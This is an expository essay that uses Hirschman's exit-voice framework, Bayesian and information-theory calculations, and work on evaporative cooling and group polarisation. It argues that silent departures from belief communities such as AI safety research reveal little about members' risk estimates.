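# Why leaving a community of belief reveals little about its beliefs, and what would make departures informative

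## What does a lost customer tell a firm?

Exit and voice are two ways of responding to an organisation that has got worse. Exit means leaving instead of trying to change it, as when a customer stops buying from a firm or a member quits a club or political party. Voice is any attempt to change the organisation, from within or from outside, by saying what is wrong with it, such as complaining to the manager or arguing at the annual meeting. The economist Albert Hirschman introduced the pair in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), and scholars have since applied it to trade unions, emigration, marriage and much else. Loyalty is his term for an attachment that keeps people in an organisation they would otherwise leave. He argues that it also makes them more likely to speak up, because people who mean to stay want it to improve.

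Hirschman wrote mostly about firms, schools and states, but people also leave epistemic communities, which are groups whose members share beliefs about some question and ways of judging evidence on it. The field of AI safety is an example. Its researchers, and the people who write on its online forums, broadly agree that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm, and they share habits for arguing about how likely that is. One habit is to state a risk estimate, which is a person's probability that advanced AI causes a specified catastrophe by a specified date, for instance "10 per cent that AI causes human extinction by 2100". Members' estimates differ, and it is tempting to average them to summarise what informed people think. When a member with a low estimate leaves, the average no longer includes that estimate, and the community sees no drop comparable to a firm's fall in sales. Economists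 understand the commercial case best, so it comes first.

### From falling quality to a repair

Hirschman starts with a firm whose product gets worse while its price stays the same, perhaps because of a careless foreman or a bad supplier. He treats such lapses as normal in any organisation and supposes that managers could fix this one if they attended to it. Some customers notice the decline and stop buying, so revenue falls. The managers see the fall, look for its cause and restore the quality.

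Two separate relationships sit inside that story. One is the number of customers who leave for a given drop in quality. The other is what managers do about a given loss of revenue, which Hirschman calls the firm's reaction function. His simplest version of it has three ranges:

- After a small loss, managers do nothing. They don't notice it, or they take it for ordinary fluctuation.
- After a middling loss, they act, and quality recovers fully.
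- After a large loss, quality doesn't recover, because the firm runs out of money before any remedy can take effect.

This means customers can leave too quickly. Hirschman thought a firm needs a mix of alert and inert customers, whereas economists usually hold that competition works better the more alert buyers are. Alert customers leave soon after quality drops, which prompts managers to act. Inert customers keep buying out of habit or inattention, and their money pays for the time the repair takes. A firm with only alert customers could fail after one bad month even if it was able to fix the problem, and managers with only inert customers would have no reason to look for one.

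An invented bakery shows how the ranges come about. It delivers bread to 1,000 households, each of which pays £20 a month. Ingredients and delivery cost £6 per household, and rent and wages come to £11,000 a month, so the bakery normally makes a monthly profit of £3,000. It has £10,000 in the bank. The number of households rises or falls by up to 50 a month, and the owner has learned to ignore changes of that size. Then flour from a new supplier makes the bread worse. Once the owner starts investigating, finding the fault and changing the flour will take three months.

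| Households that leave at once | Monthly revenue | Monthly result | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | £19,600 | £2,720 profit | The owner sees ordinary drift and does nothing |
| 150 | £17,000 | £900 profit | The owner investigates and changes the flour |
| 600 | £8,000 | £5,400 loss | The money runs out in the second month, before the new flour arrives |

With these figures, the bakery can survive the loss of at most 452 households. With the remaining 548, it loses £3,328 a month and ends the three months with £16 in the bank. So in the case where 150 leave, the 850 households that kept buying poor bread were part of the reason the bread got better.

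### The conditions for an informative exit

A shop meets several conditions more or less by accident, and the chain from departure to repair depends on all of them.

1. Somebody counts the losses. The bakery bills every household, so a departure appears in the accounts within a month even if the household never says a word.
2. The managers can trace the losses to quality. Hirschman secures this by assumption, since in his setup the price stays fixed and quality is the only thing that moves. A real owner who loses 150 households in the month when the town's largest employer closes can't be sure that the bread had anything to do with it.
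3. New arrivals don't fill the gap.
4. The loss hurts someone who is able to act. An owner who lives off the profits and also chooses the flour is about as good a case as one could ask for.

Hirschman found that exit can fail as a signal even in ordinary markets. Suppose that a second bakery across town buys from the same miller and also sells bad bread. Each bakery loses 150 annoyed households and gains the 150 that the other lost, so both owners still bill 1,000 households and take £20,000 a month. Three hundred households have switched because of bad bread, but neither owner can see this in the revenue. Hirschman discussed this under the heading "Competition as collusive behavior", because rivals who keep gaining each other's disappointed customers are as comfortable as if they had colluded. He suggested that a monopoly might serve customers better here, because customers with nowhere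 else to go would at least complain.

The bakeries miss the warning partly because they look only at the net figure. An owner who counted leavers and joiners separately would see 150 cancellations in a month that normally brings far fewer. The swap therefore hides less discontent from a firm that tracks individual customers than from one that watches only its total sales.

Hirschman's thinking began with the Nigerian railway of the 1960s, which the state ran badly and which was losing freight to trucks. It was losing even the groundnuts that northern growers sent some 800 miles to the ports, a long bulk haul on which a railway ought to win easily. The losses were counted correctly and new freight was not making up for them, yet years of competition had not forced the railway to improve. Hirschman argued that its managers could be fairly confident that public money would cover a deficit, so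 losing shippers did them little harm. The trucks also relieved the managers of their most troublesome critics, because the shippers who cared most about good service were the first to change and would have complained the most had they been stuck with the trains.

Even when all four conditions hold, the managers learn only that something is wrong. When the bakery's monthly takings fall from £20,000 to £17,000, the owner can't tell from the figure that the flour is to blame, because a late van or a rude driver would have caused the same fall. The owner has to guess the cause, try something and watch next month's takings.

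Hirschman (1980) returned to this weakness in an essay first published in 1974, which shares the main title of his book, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. He contrasted the detail in a complaint with the "bareness and blankness of silent exit", in which someone leaves without ever telling the organisation what they thought or why they left. He thought the difference mattered most where the producer knows as little as the buyer. His example was day care for small children, which parents wanted before anyone knew much about how to do it well and before there were clear standards of quality. Providers needed to learn what they were doing wrong, and they could not have learned it from falling enrolment. He drew a similar distinction within medicine. A patient who dislikes how a dentist fills teeth can change dentists, because both sides know what a good filling is. A patient with a vague complaint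 about their general health will probably do better to stay with the family doctor and keep talking, because neither of them yet knows what the problem is.

### What a complaint adds

Firms seldom publish the complaints they receive, which is one reason economists did so little to test Hirschman's ideas about voice. Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017), in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, used Twitter, where complaints to companies were public by default. They bought every tweet from August 2012 to July 2014 that mentioned one of seven large US airlines, which together carried over 80 per cent of the country's air passengers. Many of the more than 11 million tweets were about sports arenas named after airlines or about Manchester United. After removing those, retweets, the airlines' own messages and a few days distorted by a hurricane and a bomb hoax, they had 3,860,528 tweets.

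They measured quality by punctuality. For each airline, city and day, they counted the flights that left more than 15 minutes late or never left, using records that airlines must file with the US Department of Transportation. They matched tweets to cities using the home city in each person's Twitter profile. About 36 per cent of the tweets came from people whose profile named a city with a major airport, which gave a dataset of 318,077 combinations of airline, city and day across 82 cities.

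Gans and colleagues used two methods to trace reactions to their cause. They compared airlines in the same city on the same day, so a snowstorm that delayed every airline would not affect the result. They also measured each airline against its own average in that city, because raw counts would mostly have reflected its size. Delta had about 158 late or cancelled flights a day at its Atlanta hub, while US Airways had about two there.

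People tweeted more when service got worse. A rise of one standard deviation in late and cancelled flights went with a rise of 0.078 standard deviations in tweets. The effect was small, and most of the daily variation in tweets evidently had other causes. But the effect was statistically significant, and it held under several different ways of matching tweets to places and measuring their volume.

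When punctuality fell, tweets containing strings such as "delay", "cancel" or "tarmac" increased twice as much as tweets without them. Very negative tweets also increased far more than very positive ones, which rose only a little. Some of the very positive tweets probably came from passengers whom the airline had looked after well, and some were sarcasm that the software misclassified. Airline staff who read these tweets would have known that day what the passengers were angry about, and often which city they came from. A dip in ticket sales some weeks later would not have shown either. Likewise, a note about dry bread would have spared the bakery's owner a good deal of guessing.

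Hirschman saw that being able to leave affects whether customers complain in two opposing ways. Customers who can easily leave have less need to complain. But a complaint carries more weight when the customer could leave, so customers with no alternative may not think it worth the trouble. Theory alone therefore isn't enough to predict whether complaints should be more common in competitive markets or in concentrated ones.

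Gans and colleagues try to settle it by treating a complaint as one half of an informal bargain. After bad service the customer can complain, at a cost C in time and bother. The firm can respond with a concession, such as a voucher or better service later. If it offers nothing, the customer leaves for good. The customer will complain only if the expected concession is worth at least C, and the firm will grant it only if the profit that it expects from keeping the customer is at least as large. Both can be true when

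δ / (1 − δ(1 − s)) × (p − c) ≥ C

Here p − c is the price minus the cost of supply, s is the chance of bad service in any one period, and δ is the weight that the firm and the customer each put on the next period compared with the present one. If δ is 0.9 and s is 0.1, the fraction is about 4.74. With a margin of £2, the left side is about £9.50, so a customer will complain even if the trouble of doing so is equivalent to losing £5. With a margin of £1, the left side drops below £5, so the firm has too little to lose and the customer leaves without complaining. More competitors mean thinner margins, so in this model customers stop complaining as a market becomes very competitive. They may also stop complaining under a complete monopoly, because the firm knows that they will have to come back.

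The tweets fit the model's prediction for the range between those extremes. The same decline in punctuality produced an increase in tweeting that was about 85 per cent larger where an airline ran 30 to 50 per cent of a city's flights than where it ran under 15 per cent, and more than twice as large where it ran over half. The journal version, *Exit, Tweets, and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2021), reports the same pattern. *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior* (Beard, Macher and Mayo) likewise found that local telephone customers in more competitive US markets sent fewer complaints to the federal regulator.

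If the bargain is real, firms should answer their customers, starting with the most profitable. The airlines replied publicly to 21.4 per cent of all tweets. The share was higher for tweets addressed to the airline's own account, at 34.7 per cent in the working paper and 35.7 per cent in Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman's *Online Appendix to Exit, Tweets, and Loyalty*. Replies were more likely for people who mentioned a frequent-flier programme, and for people from cities where the airline ran more than 30 per cent of the flights. Passengers who got a reply were also more likely to tweet at the airline again, but this result is suggestive at best, since people who attract replies may also be people who tweet a lot.

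Gans and colleagues measured voice but not exit, the other half of Hirschman's pair, because they did not track whether the people who tweeted kept flying with the same airline. For exit they cite Nosko and Tadelis, who linked the quality of eBay's sellers to individual buyers' later purchases and found that buyers who had a worse experience were less likely to use eBay again. The airline study also doesn't show whether managers discovered any faults by reading the tweets. Complaints closely followed delays, but the airlines already knew about the delays because they reported them to the government, and that outside record of quality was what made the industry convenient to study. Abrahams and co-authors (2012), whom Gans and colleagues also cite, come closer to showing that a firm can learn from complaints. They searched social media posts about vehicles and found evidence of defects, which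 a manufacturer could use to learn that its product had got worse.

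## Why does a lost member tell a belief community so much less?

The bakery's owner could learn from lost customers because somebody counted them, the losses indicated a problem with the bread, no new households replaced them, and the owner depended on the sales for income. Suppose an AI safety researcher comes to think that her colleagues overstate the danger. She is now a doubter, meaning a member whose risk estimate is well below the community's typical one. She takes a job in another field without saying why. Her colleagues could learn as much from her departure as the owner did from a cancelled bread order only if the same conditions held, and mostly they don't.

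### The market conditions, applied to a belief

When a member leaves her job, her employer will notice because she was on its payroll, but payroll records don't include risk estimates. If she put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 1 per cent when most of her colleagues said 10, and she never wrote her figure down, nobody can record that the community has lost a lower estimate. The wider community has no payroll. Much of it consists of people who write on forums, go to conferences or work for a year on a grant, and someone who gradually stops posting has no definite leaving date.

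Reasons for leaving are also more varied than in Hirschman's simplified market. People leave research jobs because a grant runs out, a partner finds work in another city, or another employer pays more. Some may leave because they think AI is *more* dangerous than their colleagues admit and would rather campaign than do research. Anyone who assumes that a person left out of doubt could therefore be wrong even about the direction of the disagreement.

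Even if everyone knows she left because she thought the risk was low, her departure differs from a cancelled bread order. When customers find the bread dry, the bakery has a problem even if experts would disagree with them, because it has to sell bread to those customers. But the doubter may be wrong about how dangerous AI is. Her colleagues would need to hear her reasons before they could sensibly change their own estimates, and someone who leaves silently doesn't give any.

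New recruits can also hide the loss. If 110 of a community's 1,000 members leave in a year and 150 people join, the community has grown, and its members will probably feel that things are going well. The two bakeries that swapped dissatisfied customers had the same problem, but their new customers at least had a recent memory of bad bread. Many people join a belief community because they have read its arguments and been convinced, so the person who replaces a doubter is probably less likely to have doubts.

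A member's departure may not hurt the people who run the community. In his 1970 book, Hirschman uses the term "lazy monopoly" for an organisation whose managers, like those of the Nigerian railway, prefer a quiet life to a larger market and are content to see their loudest critics go elsewhere. A community of belief could be in a similar position if the people who set its agenda, such as senior researchers and the staff who award grants, keep their salaries and standing when a doubter leaves, and they may also find meetings easier without her.

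### When leaders lose little

In *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, the political scientist Scott Gehlbach (2006) worked out how this affects the members who could still speak up. In the model, an organisation's leaders and its members divide something worth 1, so if the members get x, the leaders get 1 − x. If the members leave, they get an outside payoff q_C and the leaders are left with q_L. The two payoffs add up to less than 1, so both sides could do better if the members stayed.

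The members move first. They can organise, at a cost w, and then bargain with the leaders, in which case the two sides split the gain from staying together equally. Otherwise the leaders make a single offer, and they offer the least that will stop the members from going, which is q_C. Organising is worthwhile when

w < (1 − q_C − q_L) / 2

Suppose members would get 0.3 by leaving. If the leaders would be left with 0.1, bargaining gives the members 0.6, so they will organise if the effort takes away less than 0.3. If the leaders would be left with 0.6, bargaining gives the members only 0.35, so they will organise only if the effort takes away less than 0.05. Leaders who would hardly miss their members have no reason to concede much, and the members can see this in advance. Gehlbach's example is Russia in the 1990s, where workers often accepted long wage delays without striking. The worst delays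 were at firms that dominated the local labour market and had little to fear from anyone's resignation.

So the leaders of a lazy monopoly don't feel the loss of a doubter, and the doubters who remain have less reason to argue. The model fits a belief community only loosely, because it assumes that members and leaders want opposite things, whereas people who study AI risk presumably all want the right answer. Gehlbach notes that the problem is interesting only if some conflict remains, since leaders could otherwise simply ask members how well they were leading.

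It is harder to show that leaders are ever glad to lose their critics, since dissidents may make up a large share of a country's emigrants only because they are keener to go. Separating the two explanations requires data on people who asked to leave and were refused. *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates* (Michel, Miller and Peters, 2023) uses such records from East Germany, the communist state that built the Berlin Wall in 1961 but still let an average of 25,000 people a year emigrate between 1962 and 1988. In a random sample of more than 500 application files, applicants who had actively opposed the regime were significantly more likely to get permission, especially if their opposition was more threatening or took many forms. Pensioners were also more likely than average to get permission, while professionals, whom the economy needed, were less likely.

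The regime also surveilled or imprisoned opponents who applied to leave. Michel and colleagues explain this as a way to stop people from becoming opponents just to get an exit permit. Nothing like that happens to people who leave AI safety, and a dictatorship's files can't show whether senior researchers feel relieved when a doubter leaves. Some may well miss a colleague who made good arguments. Still, the study makes it more plausible that leaders can benefit when their critics leave, and that some leaders know it.

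The East German authorities learned more from exit in one respect than a research organisation does, because people had to apply to leave, and applying revealed a discontent that many had hidden until then. A researcher who gives a month's notice reveals only that she is going elsewhere.

### What one silent departure reveals

The argument so far doesn't show how much information is missing. Here is an invented example in which doubt has a fairly strong influence on who leaves. Suppose 20 per cent of members are doubters, and in a given year 15 per cent of the doubters and 10 per cent of the others leave.

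In a community of 1,000, that means 30 of the 200 doubters and 80 of the 800 others leave. So 30 of the 110 leavers, or 27 per cent, were doubters. If a colleague knows nothing else about a member, learning that she left should raise the colleague's probability that she was a doubter from 20 to 27 per cent. Learning that she stayed should lower it from 20 to 19 per cent, since 170 of the 890 stayers are doubters.

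Bayes' rule in its odds form gives the same result. Doubters are one and a half times as likely to leave as other members, so the likelihood ratio is 1.5. Before the news, the odds that a member was a doubter were 1 to 4. Multiplying by 1.5 gives odds of 1.5 to 4, or a probability of 27 per cent. The leaver is still much more likely to have shared the typical view than to have doubted it.

Information theory has a standard measure of how much one fact reveals about another. It starts from entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a question whose answer is already certain has an entropy of 0. For a yes-or-no question where the chance of "yes" is p, the entropy is

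H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one fact reduces the entropy of another. Here the two facts are whether a member left or stayed and whether she is a doubter.

- Before any news, the chance that she is a doubter is 20 per cent, and the entropy is 0.7219 bits.
- If she left, the chance is 27.3 per cent, and the entropy is 0.8454 bits.
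- If she stayed, the chance is 19.1 per cent, and the entropy is 0.7036 bits.

Since 11 per cent of members leave and 89 per cent stay, the average entropy after the news is 0.11 × 0.8454 + 0.89 × 0.7036, or 0.7192 bits. The mutual information is 0.7219 − 0.7192, or about 0.003 bits. An honest yes or no to the question "Is your estimate well below the typical one?" would remove all 0.72 bits of uncertainty, roughly 260 times as much.

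Learning that she left makes her colleagues slightly less certain about what she believed. They were fairly confident that she wasn't a doubter, and the news brings their estimate closer to 50%.

The result depends on the leaving rates. If doubters left at 40 per cent a year, four times the rate of the others, half of those who left would be doubters. But the mutual information would still be only 0.065 bits, or 9 per cent of what an honest answer provides, because most members stay in any given year and many of those who stay are doubters. Silent departures would come close to an honest answer only if nearly all the doubters left and hardly anyone else did.

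The calculation also assumes that the colleague knows nothing else about her. In practice she may have used voice, arguing for a low estimate over lunch for two years, in which case her colleagues learn little about her views from her departure.

### Why the totals don't help

The bakery's owner also learns very little from one household's cancellation. The owner does learn from 150 cancellations in a month, because that is far more than ordinary drift would produce. Perhaps a community could likewise ignore individual departures and watch the total.

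In the invented community, 110 people leave in a typical year. If members decide independently of each other, chance will move that number by about 10 in either direction in most years. If 140 leave one year, the rise of 30 is three times the usual variation, so something has probably changed. But at least two quite different changes would produce that rise.

| What happened | Doubters who left | Others who left | Total leavers | Doubters among those remaining |
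|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical year | 30 (15%) | 80 (10%) | 110 | 170 of 890 (19.1%) |
| Doubters left at twice the usual rate | 60 (30%) | 80 (10%) | 140 | 140 of 860 (16.3%) |
| Outside jobs improved and more of the others left | 30 (15%) | 110 (13.75%) | 140 | 170 of 860 (19.8%) |

If doubters left at twice their usual rate, the community has a disagreement that it ought to look into. If other members left more often because technology companies raised their pay, the community has a problem with salaries, and doubters make up a slightly larger share of those who remain than in a typical year. Both explanations predict 140 leavers, so that total gives almost no reason to prefer either.

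There are many more possibilities. If a is the doubters' leaving rate and b is the rate for the others, the total says only that

200a + 800b = 140

This is one equation with two unknowns. It holds if 70 per cent of doubters leave and no others do, or if 17.5 per cent of the others leave and no doubters do. Both rates could also have risen, since doubters may be the most willing to accept a good offer from outside.

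The bakery's owner can use the total because all the households get the same bread. A worse loaf pushes all of them towards leaving, so it doesn't matter much which ones go. The community would have to find out how two groups within it differ, but the total adds them together. It also wouldn't notice a small shift among the doubters, because a rise in their leaving rate from 15 to 20 per cent would add ten departures, which is no more than a normal year's fluctuation.

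A comparison can narrow down the possible causes a little, as it did with the airlines and the weather. A community could compare itself with a field that hires from the same pool of people, such as machine-learning research unrelated to safety. If departures there also rose from 11 to 14 per cent, better outside jobs would be the likelier explanation. If they didn't, the cause would more likely be something specific to AI safety, but that might be a bad manager or a cancelled programme as easily as a disagreement about risk.

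### Do funding and applications work like revenue?

AI safety organisations do have numbers they watch closely. They need donations or grants to pay their staff, and many run programmes that people apply to join. If doubt spreads, some donors will probably stop giving and fewer people will probably apply, so these figures might serve the same purpose as the bakery's takings.

Losing supporters can sometimes alert a community to a problem. Suppose an institute depends on 2,000 small donors, who each follow its research and give £20 a month. If 600 of them stop giving in a year when donors to similar causes haven't become poorer, the director will notice and have a strong reason to find out why. All four of the bakery's conditions roughly hold. But the accounts won't show what the donors objected to, so the director will have to ask them.

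The comparison fails if one foundation provides most of the money. Its grant then depends on what a few people think, and they probably chose to fund the field because they already took the danger seriously. A hundred doubters could leave the institutes it supports without changing the grant. The grant might even grow if the foundation's staff decide that a field short of researchers needs more help. If the staff came to doubt the danger and cut the grant, everyone would notice, but the cut would reflect the foundation's opinion, not the opinions of the people who had left.

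Organisers can easily overlook the loss of applicants when a programme has more applicants than places. Suppose a fellowship has 20 places and 400 applicants, of whom 80 are doubters. If all 80 lose interest the next year, 320 people still apply and the organisers still fill every place. They may blame the drop on a badly timed announcement. A higher stipend or newspaper coverage of AI could also bring in 80 new applicants and leave the total unchanged. The numbers become useful when there are too few takers, for instance if the organisers offer 20 places and only eight people accept. Organisers could also ask for a risk estimate on the application form and track the answers from year to year. That would be far more informative, but it would measure voice rather than exit.

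### When departures are loud

If ten people on a team of 40 resign in the same fortnight, nobody will put it down to chance, and everyone who remains will want to know why. The best-known example of an exodus too large to ignore is East Germany in 1989, where it helped bring down the state.

For most of East Germany's history, exit had instead kept the country quiet. West Germany gave East Germans citizenship automatically and they already spoke the language, so leaving was more attractive to them than to Poles or Hungarians. The regime also pushed some of its loudest opponents to leave. In 1989 Hungary opened its border with the West, and tens of thousands of East Germans left that way. Mass demonstrations grew at the same time, and turnout at Leipzig's Monday demonstrations peaked at more than 300,000 on 6 November, a few days before the Berlin Wall fell. *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the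 German Democratic Republic* (Hirschman, 1993) examines this joint growth of flight and protest. Detlef Pollack, a Leipzig sociologist who had seen the protests up close, had pointed out that it contradicted Hirschman's earlier view of exit and voice mainly as rivals.

In a passage that Gehlbach quotes, Hirschman argued that leaving encouraged speaking this time because the government's inability to stop the flight "signaled a novel, serious, and general decline in state authority". People who had feared the police became less afraid. Gehlbach adds that the crowds leaving through Hungary may also have given East Germans, who couldn't talk openly, a better idea of how many of their neighbours were as unhappy as they were. Pfaff (2006), in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, likewise argues that the mass exit gave protesters a focal point and prompted people to speak out.

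The exodus began because a way out had opened, not necessarily because discontent had suddenly grown. In that respect it resembles the year in which 140 members leave because outside jobs have improved. But the exodus was still informative, because few people give up their home, friends and country unless they are deeply dissatisfied. The number who crossed the open border showed how many had already wanted to leave. Leaving for a better-paid technology job reveals much less, because such jobs appeal both to doubters and to people who share the typical view.

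The demands also came from people who had stayed in East Germany, not from those who had left. Some of the Leipzig demonstrators shouted that they wanted out, and others shouted that they were staying. Activists told Hirschman in 1992 that the second slogan could mean "we're staying although we don't like it" or "you won't get rid of us". On 7 December 1989 opposition groups began negotiating with the government, and free elections followed. Many of the dissidents at the table hoped for a "Third Way" between communism and capitalism, while most of the public wanted to live as well as people did in the West. Someone who asked the dissidents why so many people had left would probably have got the wrong answer.

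A community that loses ten researchers in a fortnight could make the same mistake. The colleagues who stay will talk about the departures, but what they say will be partly a guess and partly their own complaint, since some of them may have wanted changes of their own for years.

Too many departures can also reduce protest, because too few people remain to take part. Gehlbach reports that Pfaff and Kim studied East German counties and towns and found that protest rose with emigration where few people left and fell with it where many did. So a mass departure is most likely to start a useful argument when it is sudden and visible, when people give up a lot to leave, and when enough people who share the leavers' views remain to speak for them.

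### What voice conveys

In Gehlbach's model, members who have organised get a better bargain if they could also leave, and in similar models voice has no power without a threat of exit. The political scientist Leonard Schoppa objects that this misses much of what voice does. In these models, the government already knows how its policies affect people, but real governments often don't, and they find out when people speak.

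One of Schoppa's examples is a dictator who wants to raise the price of water by a factor of five but doesn't know how much people will bear. If he doubles the price first and then triples it, he can watch for early signs that people are organising and stop before he provokes a revolt. The citizens can't threaten to exit, because they can't leave or do without water. Their protests still change the policy, because he learns from them how much people will bear. Schoppa also cites research on farming societies which found that rulers were more likely to set up advisory councils where the soil varied greatly from place to place. In those areas, a ruler couldn't easily work out how much tax each district could pay, so he had a reason to let people tell him.

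This fits a belief community better than bargaining does. A doubter with no threat to make may still know of a flaw in an argument that her colleagues have missed. They would benefit from hearing about it even if they were certain she would never leave.

Schoppa is less hopeful about people who can leave with some difficulty. When leaving is very easy and the organisation depends on each member, he expects leaders to respond to exit. When leaving is impossible, he expects people to organise and speak. In between, many find leaving too much trouble but don't organise either, and others leave too readily to bother building a movement. He thinks a little more choice can make an organisation less responsive if it weakens voice without making any single departure matter much. An AI safety researcher with marketable technical skills may well be in this position, since she can find other work with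 some effort and her employer has a queue of applicants to replace her.

The political scientist Brian Barry raised a related point against Hirschman in 1974. Leaving and speaking are separate decisions, so people can speak as they leave, or stay and say nothing. In the invented community, 170 of the 200 doubters are still there at the end of a typical year. If the 170 keep quiet, their colleagues know no more about their estimates than about those of the 30 who left, but the 170 are much easier to find and ask.

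## What happens to a community's risk estimate when doubters leave unheard?

One silent departure reveals little about the person who left, but enough of them can change a community's average estimate of how dangerous AI is. If doubters leave more often than other members, the average rises even though nobody has raised their own estimate. This shift in a group's average belief when moderates or doubters leave is called evaporative cooling.

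The term "evaporative cooling" comes from physics. Physicists can cool a cloud of atoms by holding it in a trap that only the fastest atoms escape. Each escaping atom takes more than its share of the energy, so the average energy of the others falls. In *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), who writes about AI risk and founded LessWrong, a forum where people in AI safety argue about it, used the idea to explain why cults often seem to become more fervent after a prophecy fails. The usual explanation was cognitive dissonance, in which believers who have given up jobs and property can't bear to admit a mistake, so they convince themselves more firmly. Yudkowsky pointed out that a group could become more fervent without any believer becoming more fervent, if its relatively sceptical members left.

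His post also suggests, more tentatively, that once the moderating members have gone, those who remain may encourage one another and become more extreme than they were before. Psychologists call this group polarisation. Showing that it happened requires evidence that people changed their minds, whereas anyone who knows who left can calculate the effect of evaporative cooling.

### A higher average without a change of mind

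In a hypothetical community of 100 people, each member has an estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Twenty members leave.

| Estimate | Members at the start | Leavers | Stayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 15% | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| 60% | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Mean | 21.4% | 11.7% | 23.8% |
| Median | 15% | 2% | 15% |

The mean rises by 2.4 points, from 21.4 to 23.8 per cent, though all 80 stayers would give the same answer as before. The size of the rise depends on two things, the share of members who left and the gap between the stayers' mean and the leavers' mean:

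0.20 × (23.8 − 11.7) = 2.4

Now suppose the community recruits 20 people whose estimates average 30 per cent, perhaps because the most alarming arguments drew them in. It has 100 members again, and their mean estimate is 25.1 per cent. A foundation that had decided to increase its grants if the community's average passed 25 per cent would now do so, although no member had become more worried.

An observer who saw only the averages would find it hard to tell whether doubters had left or members had been persuaded. If nobody had left and the 60 members in the middle had each moved from 15 to 19 per cent, the mean would also have been 23.8. To distinguish the two, the observer would need to compare the same people's answers in both years.

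The median is steadier, staying at 15 per cent both after the 20 leave and after the recruits arrive, because so many members give that answer. But it would also stay at 15 if all 20 doubters left and nobody else did, so a community that reports only its median could lose every doubter without the figure changing.

### Do the people who remain push each other further?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2019) writes in *Conformity and the Dangers of Group Polarization* that when like-minded people discuss a question, they usually end up with a more extreme version of the view they started with. Researchers have found this in hundreds of studies in more than a dozen countries. Sunstein gives three reasons. Most of the arguments members hear support the side the group already favours. People also grow more confident when others agree with them, so someone who puts the likelihood of climate change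 at seven out of ten may move to nine. And people care how they look to the group, so they adjust towards the position it admires.

Sunstein expects departures to make all this worse, because the members who remain are more alike. The invented community initially includes 20 doubters and 20 highly alarmed members. After the departures, eight doubters and 18 highly alarmed members remain, so the arguments members hear will probably lean further towards danger. The chance that a reading group of five randomly chosen members contains no doubters rises from 32 to 58 per cent.

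An older experiment suggests that one dissenting voice can matter a great deal. The psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to match the length of a line after several actors had given the same obviously wrong answer. Sunstein reports in an earlier essay, *Deliberative Trouble?*, that people erred less than 1 per cent of the time on their own and 36.8 per cent of the time after hearing the actors. When just one other person gave the right answer, errors fell by three-quarters. He also describes experiments in which groups of six, made up of two opposed camps of three, moved towards the middle as they talked. A community with 20 doubters and 20 alarmed members is closer to that arrangement than one with eight doubters and 18 alarmed members.

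Other results in the same essay give reasons for doubt. In the largest experiment Sunstein cites, 3,000 people deliberated about punitive damages in 500 mock juries. How far a jury shifted depended on its median view before the discussion, not on how widely opinions were spread. The invented community's median is 15 per cent both before and after the doubters leave, so if the jury result carried over, their absence wouldn't make its discussions more polarising. Sunstein adds that views people have thought about a lot are the least likely to shift, which probably applies more to researchers who have argued about AI risk for years than to new recruits.

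The setting also affects whether groups become more extreme. *Modelling Group Opinion Shift to Extreme* summarises experiments in which groups became more extreme when they could talk freely and had to reach a consensus, while groups that regulated how members spoke tended to settle near their average. Forum users rarely have to reach a consensus. The experiments also brought people together only once, and when Sunstein wrote his essay, he knew of no study that had followed groups through repeated discussions.

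Theorists have tried to fill that gap with models, which give different results about where departures lead. In the simulation in *Opinion dynamics on a group structured adaptive network* (2009), people moved to another group when their opinions were far from their own group's average. Most of the resulting groups were extreme, but the few central ones were on average the largest. Carvalho and Sacks (2023), in *Radicalisation*, model an organisation that screens out moderates and recruits only radicals. It shrinks at first, then becomes larger and more extreme. If a community's doubters drift away and its recruits arrive already worried, its membership would change in a similar way without anyone planning it, though it might not grow afterwards.

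### What happened when prophecies failed

Yudkowsky's own evidence comes from a handful of groups. The Jehovah's Witnesses expected Armageddon in 1975 and the Unarians expected a fleet of spaceships, and both groups survived the disappointment. When followers of the novelist Ayn Rand learned of her long affair with Nathaniel Branden, many of them joined Branden in a looser version of her philosophy, and the institute now named after her is reportedly more fanatical than her original circle. On a mailing list that Yudkowsky belonged to, a few left-wing members insulted the libertarians until most of them left and most of the others stopped posting, after which the list's politics were much further left than before. He gives no membership counts or measurements of belief for any of these groups. The mailing list most resembles an AI safety forum, and he describes it from memory.

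Yudkowsky's other case was a group led by Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago. She predicted that a great flood would strike on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. Three psychologists, Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, joined the group under false pretences and described it in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956). In their account, the believers explained away the failure and began to seek converts eagerly, which they had hardly done before. Yudkowsky noticed that one member walked out as soon as the saucer failed to land, and he asked whether that person was more likely to be an average member or a sceptical one.

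Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, used Festinger's newly unsealed papers to argue that the book's main claims are false. Martin and her followers had been seeking converts for months before the predicted date. Afterwards she told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and the group dissolved. The researchers had also helped sustain the group's belief. Riecken let the group treat him as a spiritual authority. On the night of the failure he went outside, then came back and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin wrote the message explaining why the world had been spared only after this announcement.

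Some readers think Kelly goes too far. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* quotes the historian Aaron Gulyas, who objects that Martin and her closest followers became more committed to UFOs in general after the prophecy failed. In *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one commenter sees little evidence for Kelly's charge that the psychologists knew their claims were false. Neither objection shows that the group became stronger after the failure, since it soon ceased to exist.

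The case does offer some support for the idea that the least committed leave first. As Kelly notes, the book sorted the 33 people who attended meetings in East Lansing, Michigan, into eight who were heavily committed, seven who were somewhat doubtful and 18 who could hardly be called members. One new follower went out for a drink with her boyfriend after an early disappointment and never returned. Several others had left before the final deadline. Martin and the married couple who were her chief supporters later went to Latin America to study supposed messages from aliens. They were surely keener than the average attender had been, but the three of them are a poor example of a community that radicalised.

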